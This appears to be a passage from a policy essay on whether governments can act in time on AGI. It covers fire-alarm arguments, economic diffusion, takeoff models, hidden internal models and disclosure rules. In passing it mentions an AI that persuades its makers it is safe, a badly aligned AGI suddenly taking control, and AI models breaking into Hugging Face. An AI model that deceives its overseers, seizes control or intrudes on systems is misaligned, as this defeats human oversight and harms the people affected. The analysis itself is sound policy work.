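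He also concedes that his main argument is inconclusive, because the point of no return could come just as growth speeds up, or years later. He thinks this supports his view, because it would mean growth and the point of no return are only loosely connected. He accepts that the market value of the leading AI companies would be a much better metric than output.

### Waiting for a signal that makes it respectable to act

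Kokotajlo worries mainly about how late the evidence arrives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, thinks people might not act even on early evidence. In terms of the inequality, he expects *A*, the time to reach agreement, to last until AGI exists.

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it. If each student had an independent 75% chance of reporting it, at least one would have done so in 98% of groups. The usual explanation is that people try to look calm while they check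 how others are reacting, so each person takes the others' calm as a sign of safety.

Yudkowsky says a fire alarm solves this problem because, when it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. It works even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is stronger evidence of a fire. He argues that no advance in AI short of AGI itself will have the same effect, because people will always be able to dispute what it means. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, observers could conclude that chess needed less intelligence than they had thought, rather than that machines had become much more intelligent.

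The people closest to a breakthrough may not see it coming either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. Yudkowsky picked these cases because the experts were wrong, so they don't show how often experts are wrong. He accepts that other people had said "fifty years" when it was about fifty years. He argues that being far from a breakthrough can feel the same as being two years away from it, because in both cases nobody yet sees how to make it.

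Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom thought AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered hesitantly. One said that a robot would not be able to empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other predicted that AI would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, AI improved greatly on these sentences but did not reach 80%. Yudkowsky concludes that people who cannot say what AI will be unable to do in two years have no basis for confidence about what it will be unable to do in ten.

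Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, agrees that fear of looking foolish makes people less cautious, but she rejects the idea that they need an alarm to overcome it (Grace 2021). Even real fire alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm rang. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in 1979, all in its restaurant, where some customers had been reluctant to leave before finishing their meals. Grace thinks alarms save lives mostly by waking sleeping people, and partly because somebody in authority tells everyone to go outside.

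People have also acted on many dangers without one decisive signal. In the 1970s, after a few worried scientists had investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the theory that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer, and several countries banned them. Biologists held a conference on the risks of recombinant DNA, although some of their colleagues objected until the end. Grace expects concern about AI to grow in the same uneven way, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking first. That makes *A* long but not endless. She admits that this process doesn't look obviously adequate. Her examples don't show whether it would be fast enough, since governments had decades to deal with the ozone layer.

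She adds that people build fire alarms by deciding in advance, while nobody is frightened, how much smoke should set off the siren and what everyone should do when it sounds. For AI, she thinks a change in what respected people say is more likely than a technical advance to work as an alarm, because others have then taken responsibility for judging the danger.

### The alarm of September 2026

The public reaction to AI in 2026 offers a partial test of these two views. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X, accusing it and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly towards AI that improves itself. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the posts were viewed 169 million times within five days, 28 times the figure for the safety researcher Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*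 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but published a plan to keep building.

Before then, public protest had been modest. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* had observed that protests about future superintelligence could "only rally so many people". After the resignation, Democratic and Republican politicians both began talking about the need for action, "for the first time in memory" according to Angus's *THE ALARM BELLS ARE RINGING* (2026).

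Yudkowsky had predicted that any general panic would come by coincidence, perhaps because of a Hollywood film, and would focus on relatively trivial dangers. He was wrong about the focus, since the fear that spread in September was of human extinction. He also seems to have been wrong about the coincidence. In Lambert's account, *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), earlier warnings failed to spread alarm because the public wasn't receptive, but the break-in at Hugging Face and the Navier–Stokes proof had changed that by the time Coxon resigned. If so, the alarm depended on what AI could do, even though a resignation set it off.

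This fits Grace's view better. Concern had built up over years before an insider resigned and a senior colleague agreed with him, which made it easier for others to speak. A resignation can make other people feel freer to worry, even though it is weak evidence about how near AGI is, since a worried researcher might have resigned in any year.

Yudkowsky was right that no sign would be beyond dispute. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, grants that Coxon's fear seems sincere but argues that Coxon had feared AGI long before joining the industry, and that an organised network with media experience helped spread his message. If Goertzel is right, the date of the alarm depended partly on when campaigners chose to speak. The alarm also did not quickly settle what to do. On 23 November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quoted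 a congresswoman asking how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn of catastrophe before the country regulated the industry. People who are equally frightened of AI can still want very different laws, whereas the response to a fire alarm is obvious.

### The economists' version

More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, made a milder form of the timing argument in a short statement released on 13 July, two months before Coxon resigned. They said that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They concluded that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these effects and to build institutions that steer AI towards helping people.

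Anton Korinek, one of the statement's four organisers, summed up the timing argument as "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". The line comes from a comment that accompanied the statement, not from the signed text, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, added that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, but AI may give them only a few years.

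This version of the argument doesn't assume a point of no return. If a government sets up retraining and income support three years after millions of people have lost their jobs, the programmes can still help, but those people have already gone three years without them. *H* is then the time until the harm begins, and each year of delay adds to the harm. This premise is much easier to accept than a permanent loss of control, which may be one reason the statement attracted people who disagree about AI. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who has called much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless", signed it because he wants to redirect AI so that it benefits workers.

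The statement's breadth is also its weakness, because it calls for incentives, guardrails and institutions without naming any particular ones, and nobody can estimate how long an unnamed measure will take. Its request for research is more specific, and research could shorten *L*. Lichtenberg reports that Brynjolfsson, another of the organisers, already updates his payroll figures almost in real time, which nearly removes the publication lag for the workers they cover.

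### A deadline nobody can date

Nobody knows how long *H* is. Governments can safely wait for the statistics if it is 20 years, but if it is six months, even an indicator that leads by a year comes too late. In the illustrative example, the late indicator works if *H* is more than 5.5 years and the early one works if *H* is more than 1 year, so the choice between them matters only if *H* is between 1 and 5.5 years. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that *H* is in that range should expect a 40% chance that waiting will turn success into failure. If they put the chance at 2%, they could reasonably wait, especially since acting early on a false alarm also does harm.

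Very capable AI might help companies adopt it, so the late indicator would appear sooner. But the same ability would probably also bring the point of no return closer. Suppose that everything AI can speed up happens three times as fast, while statisticians, ministers and parliaments work at their usual pace. Diffusion then takes 8 months instead of 2 years, and *H* falls from 3 years to 1. The measure takes effect after about 4.2 years, so it is 3.2 years late instead of 2.5. Faster diffusion helps only if *H* doesn't shrink with it, or if governments also speed up.

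Governments may be able to lengthen *H*. In an interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo set out *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for delaying superintelligence. A delay would give other measures more time to work, but governments would first need time to agree on it and enforce it.

There may also be no single point of no return. Kokotajlo allows that people could lose influence gradually over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. If the loss is gradual, acting late is less effective than acting early but still better than doing nothing. Suppose that a measure loses half its effect for every two years between the arrival of the capability and the start of the measure. A measure that begins after 1 year then has 71% of its full effect, and one that begins after 5.5 years has 15%.

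The deadline also depends on the measure. A law that requires safety tests before release can't stop a system that people have already downloaded, but a government might still be able to control the data centres the system needs to run on a large scale. Each measure has its own *P* and *H*, so "too late" has a clear meaning only for a particular measure. A government that has missed the deadline for a light rule may still have time for a drastic one, though the drastic rule will probably be more burdensome.

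Smaller failures might give warning before a catastrophe. Kokotajlo counts such warnings among the features of a slow takeoff. In one of his scenarios, growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year with hardly any warning in the statistics, but people have had plenty of warning from earlier accidents and from very profitable weaker systems. The break-in at Hugging Face was such a failure, and according to Lambert it helped prepare the public for September's alarm. Warnings of this kind are the best reason to doubt that governments will have to wait for economic data.

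But a failure gives warning only if people notice it, understand it and still have time to act. An AI clever enough to persuade its makers that it is safe might not fail visibly, and the accidents people see may come from less capable systems with different faults. Yudkowsky doubts that institutions that ignored many earlier signs will suddenly respond well to a new one. His example is a country that protects its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords and still doesn't change the system after thieves reveal a hundred million of them. What happened in September is some evidence against him, since politicians who had paid little attention to the subject began to discuss it.

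### When missing evidence counts

Anyone who explains away missing evidence risks making a claim that nothing could disprove. As long as growth stays normal, someone who believes in long lags can say every year that the boom hasn't had time to start. One commenter replying to Yudkowsky accepted that a secret laboratory might already have powerful AI, but objected that the lack of any sign of it is still weak evidence that no such laboratory exists.

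Normal economic growth is stronger evidence against AGI the longer AGI is supposed to have existed. Suppose AGI would have a 10% chance of showing up in growth figures within one year and a 95% chance within ten years. For simplicity, suppose also that growth figures never falsely indicate AGI. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI has existed for one year should lower that only to about 18% after seeing normal growth. If the claim is that AGI has existed for ten years, the same 20% should fall to about 1%. A long lag can therefore explain missing evidence only for a limited time, and people who rely on a lag should say in advance how long it is.

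For some years, normal economic growth may remain weak evidence that AI has stalled. Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected AI to be far more capable by 2030, but expected American output, productivity and labour force participation to stay close to their past trends. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress, in which they thought growth could rise sharply. If they are right, normal economic figures in 2030 will be evidence against that scenario but will not show that AI has stalled.

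Other evidence could count against the timing argument much sooner. If time horizons stopped growing or AI research automation levelled off, supporters of the argument could not blame slow diffusion, because neither depends on how quickly ordinary companies adopt AI. Forecasters can also test the assumptions behind their estimates of economic growth. Published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, and AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the range to three assumptions whose predictions people can already check.

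## How quickly effects follow capability, and who sees the capability first

People who accept the timing argument and people who reject it disagree mostly about facts. They differ on how long AI takes to change the economy once it can, how fast it will improve once it does much of the AI research itself, and how long a company can have a powerful system before outsiders learn of it. Slow adoption delays the economic indicators, rapid improvement brings the point of no return closer, and secrecy can delay even the indicators that should come early.

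### Dynamos and chatbots

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station opened in New York in 1882, but electricity did little for factory productivity until the 1920s. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which gained them little. The large gains came when they gave every machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, but this required them to rebuild factories and learn new ways of running them. The economic historian Paul David drew attention to this delay in 1990, when computers had also failed to raise productivity much, and Sarma and colleagues cite his article as a leading precedent for slow diffusion.

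The length of the delay depends on the starting date. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) dates electricity's breakthrough to 1879–82 and its first usable product to 1896, when a transmission line began carrying power from Niagara Falls. The factory gains of the early 1920s came about 40 years after the breakthrough and 25 years after the product. For AI, the paper's equivalent dates are 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet appeared, and 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. If AI followed the same schedule, large productivity gains would arrive between about 2045 and 2052.

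ChatGPT's early growth suggests a much faster schedule. It had 100 million users within two months, and Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that Instagram and Netflix took years longer. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Anthropic (2025) reports that 40% of American employees used AI at work, double the share two years earlier, whereas electricity took more than 30 years to spread from cities to farm households. Anthropic plausibly attributes AI's faster spread to the fact that it runs on computers and networks people already have, and that they can use it by typing or speaking.

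But these figures count users, while David was interested in output. A fairer comparison measures the time between equivalent events for each technology. The personal computer took ten years to go from the first microprocessor (1971) to a mass standard, the IBM PC (1981). AI also took ten years, from AlexNet (2012) to ChatGPT (2022). *AI and the Two Margins of Work* calls the spread of AI at work "fast but not without precedent" and says firms are adopting it later than their own workers, as they did with electricity and the PC.

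### Safety, organisation and regulation

Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that AGI is a milestone, made the best-known case for slow diffusion in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world as profoundly as electricity did, but over decades. In slides for a talk, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers discover a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and organisations and laws adapt. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so speeding up the first does little to shorten the others.

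Safety limits how fast developers can learn from real use. Self-driving cars took decades partly because companies had to start with a few, study their mistakes and then add more. Putting a million experimental cars on the road would have sooner revealed which rare situations make them crash, but it would have been too dangerous. Narayanan thinks more of AI will face this limit as developers run out of internet text and have to learn from real use instead. Slow adoption would then also slow the technology's improvement.

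Organisations are slow for the same reason the factory owners were. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that earlier software has already sped up many of the steps that AI now speeds up further, so the remaining bottlenecks are often steps that AI doesn't touch. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks. In some fields, faster work may produce little of value. For example, if the lawyers on both sides of a case can draft documents in half the time, they may send each other twice as many.

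Regulation adds years in some fields and hardly any in others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that programmers widely adopted coding assistants one to four years after their release. Medical AI systems that match human accuracy in research often need three to five more years for regulators to approve them, hospitals to install them and doctors to learn to use them. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise and equipment to adopt AI.

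Narayanan uses radiology to show how long a job can outlast a forecast of its end. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasts now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan observes that this growth doesn't seem to be due to any identified ability at which radiologists still beat AI.

The usual objection is that much more capable AI could remove these obstacles, for example by reading a company's procedures, writing the software to connect its systems and coaching its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of the limits lie outside the AI, so improving its design won't remove them. They are right about some limits. An AI could write a hospital's application for approval overnight, but a regulator might still want two years of results from patients. Their argument is less convincing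 for old routines, because a new company built around AI has none to change and can take customers from companies that have them.

### Many users, few hours

Narayanan and Kapoor think the evidence for rapid adoption is weak. They accept that a company can now give hundreds of millions of people a new ability in a day, but they call this deployment, and say that diffusion depends on how much people use the ability and for what. They think the famous comparison of ChatGPT's early growth with that of other apps is misleading. Social networks grow slowly at first because they are of little use to people whose friends haven't joined, and Spotify initially admitted people only by invitation. ChatGPT's growth also slowed. A year after reaching 100 million users, it apparently had only 200 million, but it would have had 700 million if it had kept adding 50 million a month.

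Their most striking figure is that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users tried its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them. But use of these models rose dramatically in August 2025, when OpenAI began to choose between models automatically. This weakens their case, because a product update removed a barrier to adoption without users having to learn anything.

More recent data still show wide but fairly shallow use. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated on 18 November 2026, reports that the number of individual users is still growing in two of three surveys and that about a quarter of users say they use AI daily. Firms expect only modest increases in their own adoption, but their executives answered between May and July, before the autumn's strongest models came out. Anthropic's *Economic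 Index March 2026 report* finds that people use Claude most in rich countries and for a fairly small set of specialised tasks.

Hours are a better measure of depth than users. Narayanan's slides say that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The effect on productivity is roughly

gain = share of hours × share of time saved

If AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours, the gain is about 0.1% to 0.9%. For a 10% gain at the same saving, people would have to use AI for 40% of their working hours, at least eleven times as much. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* also cites Danish research consistent with effects this small. That research rules out changes of more than 2% in workers' earnings or hours two years after adoption.

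Someone who expects slow diffusion should therefore reconsider if AI's share of working hours climbs from a few per cent to a third within two or three years, or if hospitals start to adopt new systems in months. Someone who expects fast diffusion should reconsider if, by the end of 2028, the models of late 2026 have hardly changed AI's share of working hours or the speed at which hospitals adopt new systems. Neither result would be conclusive. Sarma and colleagues point out that today's adoption figures may be a poor guide to systems that can solve their own deployment problems, and that people may have to see such systems at work to settle the question.

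### Why both sides can use slow diffusion

Slow diffusion gives people more time to prepare for some harms. For example, AI can't put millions of people out of work until thousands of employers have adopted it. But other harms don't depend on wide adoption. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They therefore rely on better defences, rather than slow diffusion, to protect people from AI-assisted attacks.

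In the earlier example, diffusion took 2 years, the point of no return came 3 years after the capability, and a government that waited for economic evidence acted 2.5 years too late. Suppose diffusion takes 10 years instead. If the harm needs wide use, the point of no return comes 8 years later, in year 11. The economic evidence also comes 8 years later, so a government that waits for it is still 2.5 years late, but one that acts on earlier signs gains 8 years. If the harm doesn't need wide use, the point of no return stays at year 3. The measure of a government that waits for economic evidence then takes effect in year 13.5, which is 10.5 years too late.

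Slow diffusion can reassure a person who worries about unemployment, while a person who worries about cyberattacks or a loss of control can think it hides how capable AI has become, even if the two may agree on every adoption figure. The companies that build AI are an exception to slow diffusion, since they can use a new model before they finish training it.

### Davidson's model of takeoff

If AI companies use their own systems for research, better AI can help produce even better AI. Tom Davidson, who analysed METR's findings at Anthropic, built a detailed model of this loop in 2023. His *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. Cognitive tasks are whatever people do with their brains or could do remotely, including a plumber's diagnosis of a leak.

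Davidson weights each task by its share of what people earned in 2020, so later price changes don't matter. "Readily" means organisations could get the AI working profitably within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to run the copies needed to replace the people.

In the model, companies spend more on chips and research, which lets them train more powerful AI. The new AI can do more tasks, including some in chip design and software research. Those fields then advance faster, so the next AI is more powerful again. Five inputs largely determine how long this takes:

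- how much computing power it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task
- how much less is enough for AI that can do 20% of them
- how fast spending on chips and research grows
- how much progress extra research brings as the easiest ideas run out
- how far the tasks that AI can't do hold up the rest

As a simplified example, suppose that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective computing power as 20% automation, where "effective" means that better software counts as if it were more chips. If effective computing power grows tenfold every year, takeoff lasts four years. Suppose also that AI's help makes each tenfold step a quarter shorter than the last. The four steps then take 12, 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months, or a little under three years in total. If full automation takes only 100 times as much computing power, the first two steps are enough and takeoff lasts 21 months. The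 gap in computing power between 20% and full automation can therefore affect the length of takeoff more than AI's help does.

Davidson's median estimate in 2023 was about three years. Sarma and colleagues summarise the result more loosely as a few years rather than decades under a wide range of assumptions, because even partial automation speeds up later progress. They also report that in many versions of the model, AI transforms much of the world before it can do everything people can, so people get plenty of warning.

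The estimate's accuracy depends on its inputs, and nobody can measure the most important ones directly. Sarma and colleagues note that the output depends mostly on how fast and how far research automation is assumed to go, and that independent researchers have not systematically replicated the model. The model is most useful for identifying which assumption two people disagree about.

Davidson also distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in effects. In his model, if buildings, machines and technology stayed as they were, even an infinite amount of cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold, because thinking alone can't produce physical goods such as houses. Regulation could also hold back the effects. In his extreme case, it keeps AI out of the economy until a badly aligned AGI suddenly takes control, so output gives no warning even though capabilities have been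 rising for years.

### Years of progress per year

Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, measures takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. If AI became able in 2028 to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, she asks, how many years of progress, at the pace of the last two decades, would the fields then make in each calendar year?

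| View | What happens once AI can do all this thinking | Physical signs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, then achieves centuries of progress in months, weeks or days | Hardly any |
| Slow takeoff | AI speeds up its own progress only as machines take over the physical work behind it too, but the world is still unrecognisable within years | Clear |
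| No takeoff | Research goes modestly faster, or merely avoids slowing down | None |

The rate of progress in these fields determines how much of an advantage a lead in AI gives. If they made 100 years of progress a year, a country six months ahead in AI would have weapons 50 years ahead of its rival's, compared with about seven months ahead if they made 1.2 years of progress a year. Cotra suspects that many people who aren't worried about extinction now expect AGI very soon but expect it to transform the physical world very slowly, so they still disagree with those who are worried, but about when that transformation will happen rather than when AGI will arrive.

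Her comparison also suggests that if batteries, materials and robots start to improve several times faster while human scientists are still in charge, that is good evidence for a slow takeoff. Ordinary progress is harder to interpret, because people would see it if no takeoff were coming, but also until the last few months before a fast one. They could distinguish those two cases in time only with evidence from inside AI companies.

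### Thinking faster than the experiments

The main argument against a fast takeoff is that research needs experiments as well as ideas. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and the same number of chips can't run a million times as many experiments. Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent bottleneck" view, in which AI far beyond human ability could arrive a decade or more after AI fully automates research, because ideas get harder to find or hardware and data run short. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that improving its own design can't get an AI past the external limits on building powerful systems. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

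Much of this dispute comes down to how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. The generalised mean, the formula that Fourati used to combine test scores, can express this too. Let *L* be research labour, *K* computing power for experiments, and *R* the rate at which researchers find better methods, with each set to 1 at the start:

*R* = [(*L*ᵖ + *K*ᵖ) / 2]^(1/p)

The lower *p* is, the more the scarcer input limits how much the other can add. As *p* approaches 0, the formula becomes √(*L* × *K*), which Cotra's estimate of how much AI labour it takes to double the pace of progress uses. The table shows the results when *K* stays at 1.

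| Value of *p* | *R* with 100 times the labour | Highest possible *R* | Labour needed to triple *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | No limit | 9 times |
| −½ | 3.3 | 4 | About 42 times |
| −1 | Just under 2 | 2 | Impossible |

An intelligence explosion could run on software alone for a while if *p* = 0, but would stall almost at once, until more chips were available, if *p* = −1. The best evidence for choosing between these values is METR's 2026 finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. If methods had to improve about three times as fast to produce that doubling, and computing power grew only at its old rate, *p* can't be as low as −1. Davidson reached a similar conclusion. The inference is shaky because METR's plausible range for the speed-up went down to 1.3 times, and because a value such as −½ would allow today's acceleration but still stop it soon afterwards.

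The value of *p* might also change. AI researchers could learn to get the same information from smaller experiments, which would let them do more research with each chip. Or they could use up the small experiments first and be left with questions they can answer only with full-sized training runs.

The most useful observation would come from a company whose AI labour grew much faster than its computing power for experiments. If its agents did ten times as much research and methods improved several times faster, that would weaken the case for bottlenecks, while improvement at the old rate would weaken the case for a fast takeoff. A rise in the automated share of research wouldn't settle the disagreement because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a company may need more automation just to keep up its current pace.

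### The model behind the proof

Outsiders can't make these observations unless companies let them, and they may not know which models a company has. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it was already using a better internal model. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company had been training this model since 28 August, and calls it "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". On 1 September, OpenAI put agents running on that model to work on the open Millennium Prize problems.

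The agents worked in groups, each trying a different version of a problem. About 100 of them first spent roughly 50 hours solving a related question about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on. A group of about 10,000 found the proof on 5 September, some 88 hours after the first agents started. While the agents worked, OpenAI replaced their model with a further-trained version. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars.

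If 10,000 agents had worked for all 88 hours, they would have put in about a century of continuous work. That shows how much AI labour a company can apply to one question within days. It isn't evidence against experimental bottlenecks, because a mathematical proof doesn't require experiments.

The public learned of the model on 8 September, eleven days after its training began, because OpenAI chose to announce it. If the agents had failed, the company would have had much less to announce. Competitors can hear of such developments earlier. OpenAI started the project because of a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. It later traced the rumour to an Anthropic employee and a mathematician at New York University. The rumour was early but wrong, since the two had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity.

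### How far ahead of the public

Few companies publish when their staff start using a model, so any estimate of the usual gap before public release is rough. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research and released it to the public about a year later. The Navier–Stokes model was in use on 1 September and still unreleased on the 8th, so its gap was at least a week. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the frontier and what the public can use at "at most a few months, not years". A few months is a reasonable guess for today, though a gap of about a year is possible and has happened before.

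This guess could be too low, because outsiders learn about internal models mostly when a company releases them, boasts about them or loses control of them. A model that a company quietly kept for its own use would not be among the known cases.

When progress is faster, a delay of a few months before the public sees a model can also hide a larger gap in capability. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as reports in November suggested, a model three months ahead of the public can finish tasks about 1.8 times as long. At seven months the factor is almost 4, and at a year it is 10. In 2022, when horizons were doubling about every seven months, a seven-month lead only doubled the length of the tasks a model could finish.

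### What companies have to disclose

Disclosure rules mostly apply when a company releases a model or when something goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, examines this duty using the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as a test case. It argues that the duty has important limits, and that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret it in light of the law's purpose. It also argues that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. The EU Act does allow European regulators to share what they learn with their American counterparts.

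Even a perfect incident-reporting rule would not cover a model that works as intended. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem harmed nobody, so there was no incident to report, yet their success was among the year's strongest signs that AI was advancing quickly.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI comes closer to covering internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The office may therefore learn something early, but only what the company concluded about its own risks. The public may learn nothing, because the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

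Voluntary commitments leave similar gaps. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to send regulators a safety report before they put a model on the market, but their staff may have used it for months by then. Outside audits such as METR's at Anthropic are also voluntary. According to Sarma and colleagues, companies still own the most informative data, such as internal measures of productivity and records of changes to code.

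Outsiders would know far more than they do now if they had logs of when companies first used each model internally. If inspectors compared these logs with release dates for a year and found that every strong model reached the public within weeks, there would be less reason to fear hidden capability. Finding models that had done months of research without any announcement would be a reason to stop trusting public benchmarks for early warning. The inspectors would also have to test the unreleased models, since two companies that each wait three months to release a model could be hiding very different advances.

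## Acting before the evidence is complete

Inspectors with access to company logs would give governments much better evidence, but for now governments have to make decisions using signals such as test scores, time horizons, partial figures on research automation and occasional accidents. Even people who consider these signals unreliable disagree about whether to act on them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments that act early may commit themselves to ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma would be mild if a measure took only weeks to put into effect, because governments could then wait with less risk.

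### How long real measures take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, with no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations, which were under way when ChatGPT came out. The Act became law in August 2024. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026.

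California was faster. A state senator introduced its law on frontier AI in January 2025, the governor signed it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. But the same senator had introduced a stricter bill in February 2024, which the governor vetoed. If we count from that bill, the process took almost two years.

Six American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments released on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord*, the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

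| Measure | Start | First effect | Time | May a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months | No |
| California's frontier AI law | Bill, January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year | No |
| White House accord | Signing, September 2026 | Deadline in December 2026 | 3 months | Yes |

The accord's three months exclude the time officials spent drafting it, so the comparison makes it look slightly faster than it was. It was quick partly because no legislature had to pass it, but for the same reason a company can withdraw from it. An indicator that gives 18 months' warning leaves enough time for an accord or a law like California's, but not for another AI Act.

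A government may also never reach a decision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first testified to Congress in 2023 and expected it to set up a "basic framework" for advanced AI. He told Axios in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that this still hadn't happened. He blamed the speed of the technology and the difficulty of getting Congress to do anything big.

### How sure is sure enough?

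A simple rule shows how much certainty a decision needs. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *F* the cost of acting needlessly, and *M* the cost of failing to act when the danger is real. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is therefore the better choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If *M* is nine times *F*, the threshold is 10%. Once the probability passes that threshold, a government should act even if the danger is probably not real, for the same reason people insure houses that will probably never burn down.

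An early indicator can raise the probability of a danger past a threshold like this even when most of its alarms are false. Suppose that a danger has a 5% chance of being real, and that an indicator goes off 90% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't. In 1,000 such situations, the danger is real in 50, and the indicator goes off in 45 of them. It also goes off in 190 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 235 alarms are correct, so an alarm raises the probability that the danger is real from 5% to about 19%.

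That is above 10%, so the government should act, even though it will be wrong roughly four times in five. If the indicator is not triggered, the probability falls to about 0.7%.

A positive result from a second indicator with the same error rates would raise the probability from 19% to about 52% if the two indicators' errors were independent. Indicators of AGI seldom have independent errors, so a second positive result would usually raise the probability by less. For example, puzzle scores and time horizons both depend largely on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so both could overstate what AI can do in an ordinary office.

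The threshold also depends on how well the measure works. If a measure prevents only half the harm, the threshold rises from 10% to about 18%, and the 19% alarm barely justifies acting. A measure that prevents no harm is never worth taking, however likely the danger is.

The rule considers only whether to act now or never, but a government can often wait three months for a better test. Waiting may be worthwhile even when the probability is above the threshold, provided that it leaves enough time for the measure to take effect.

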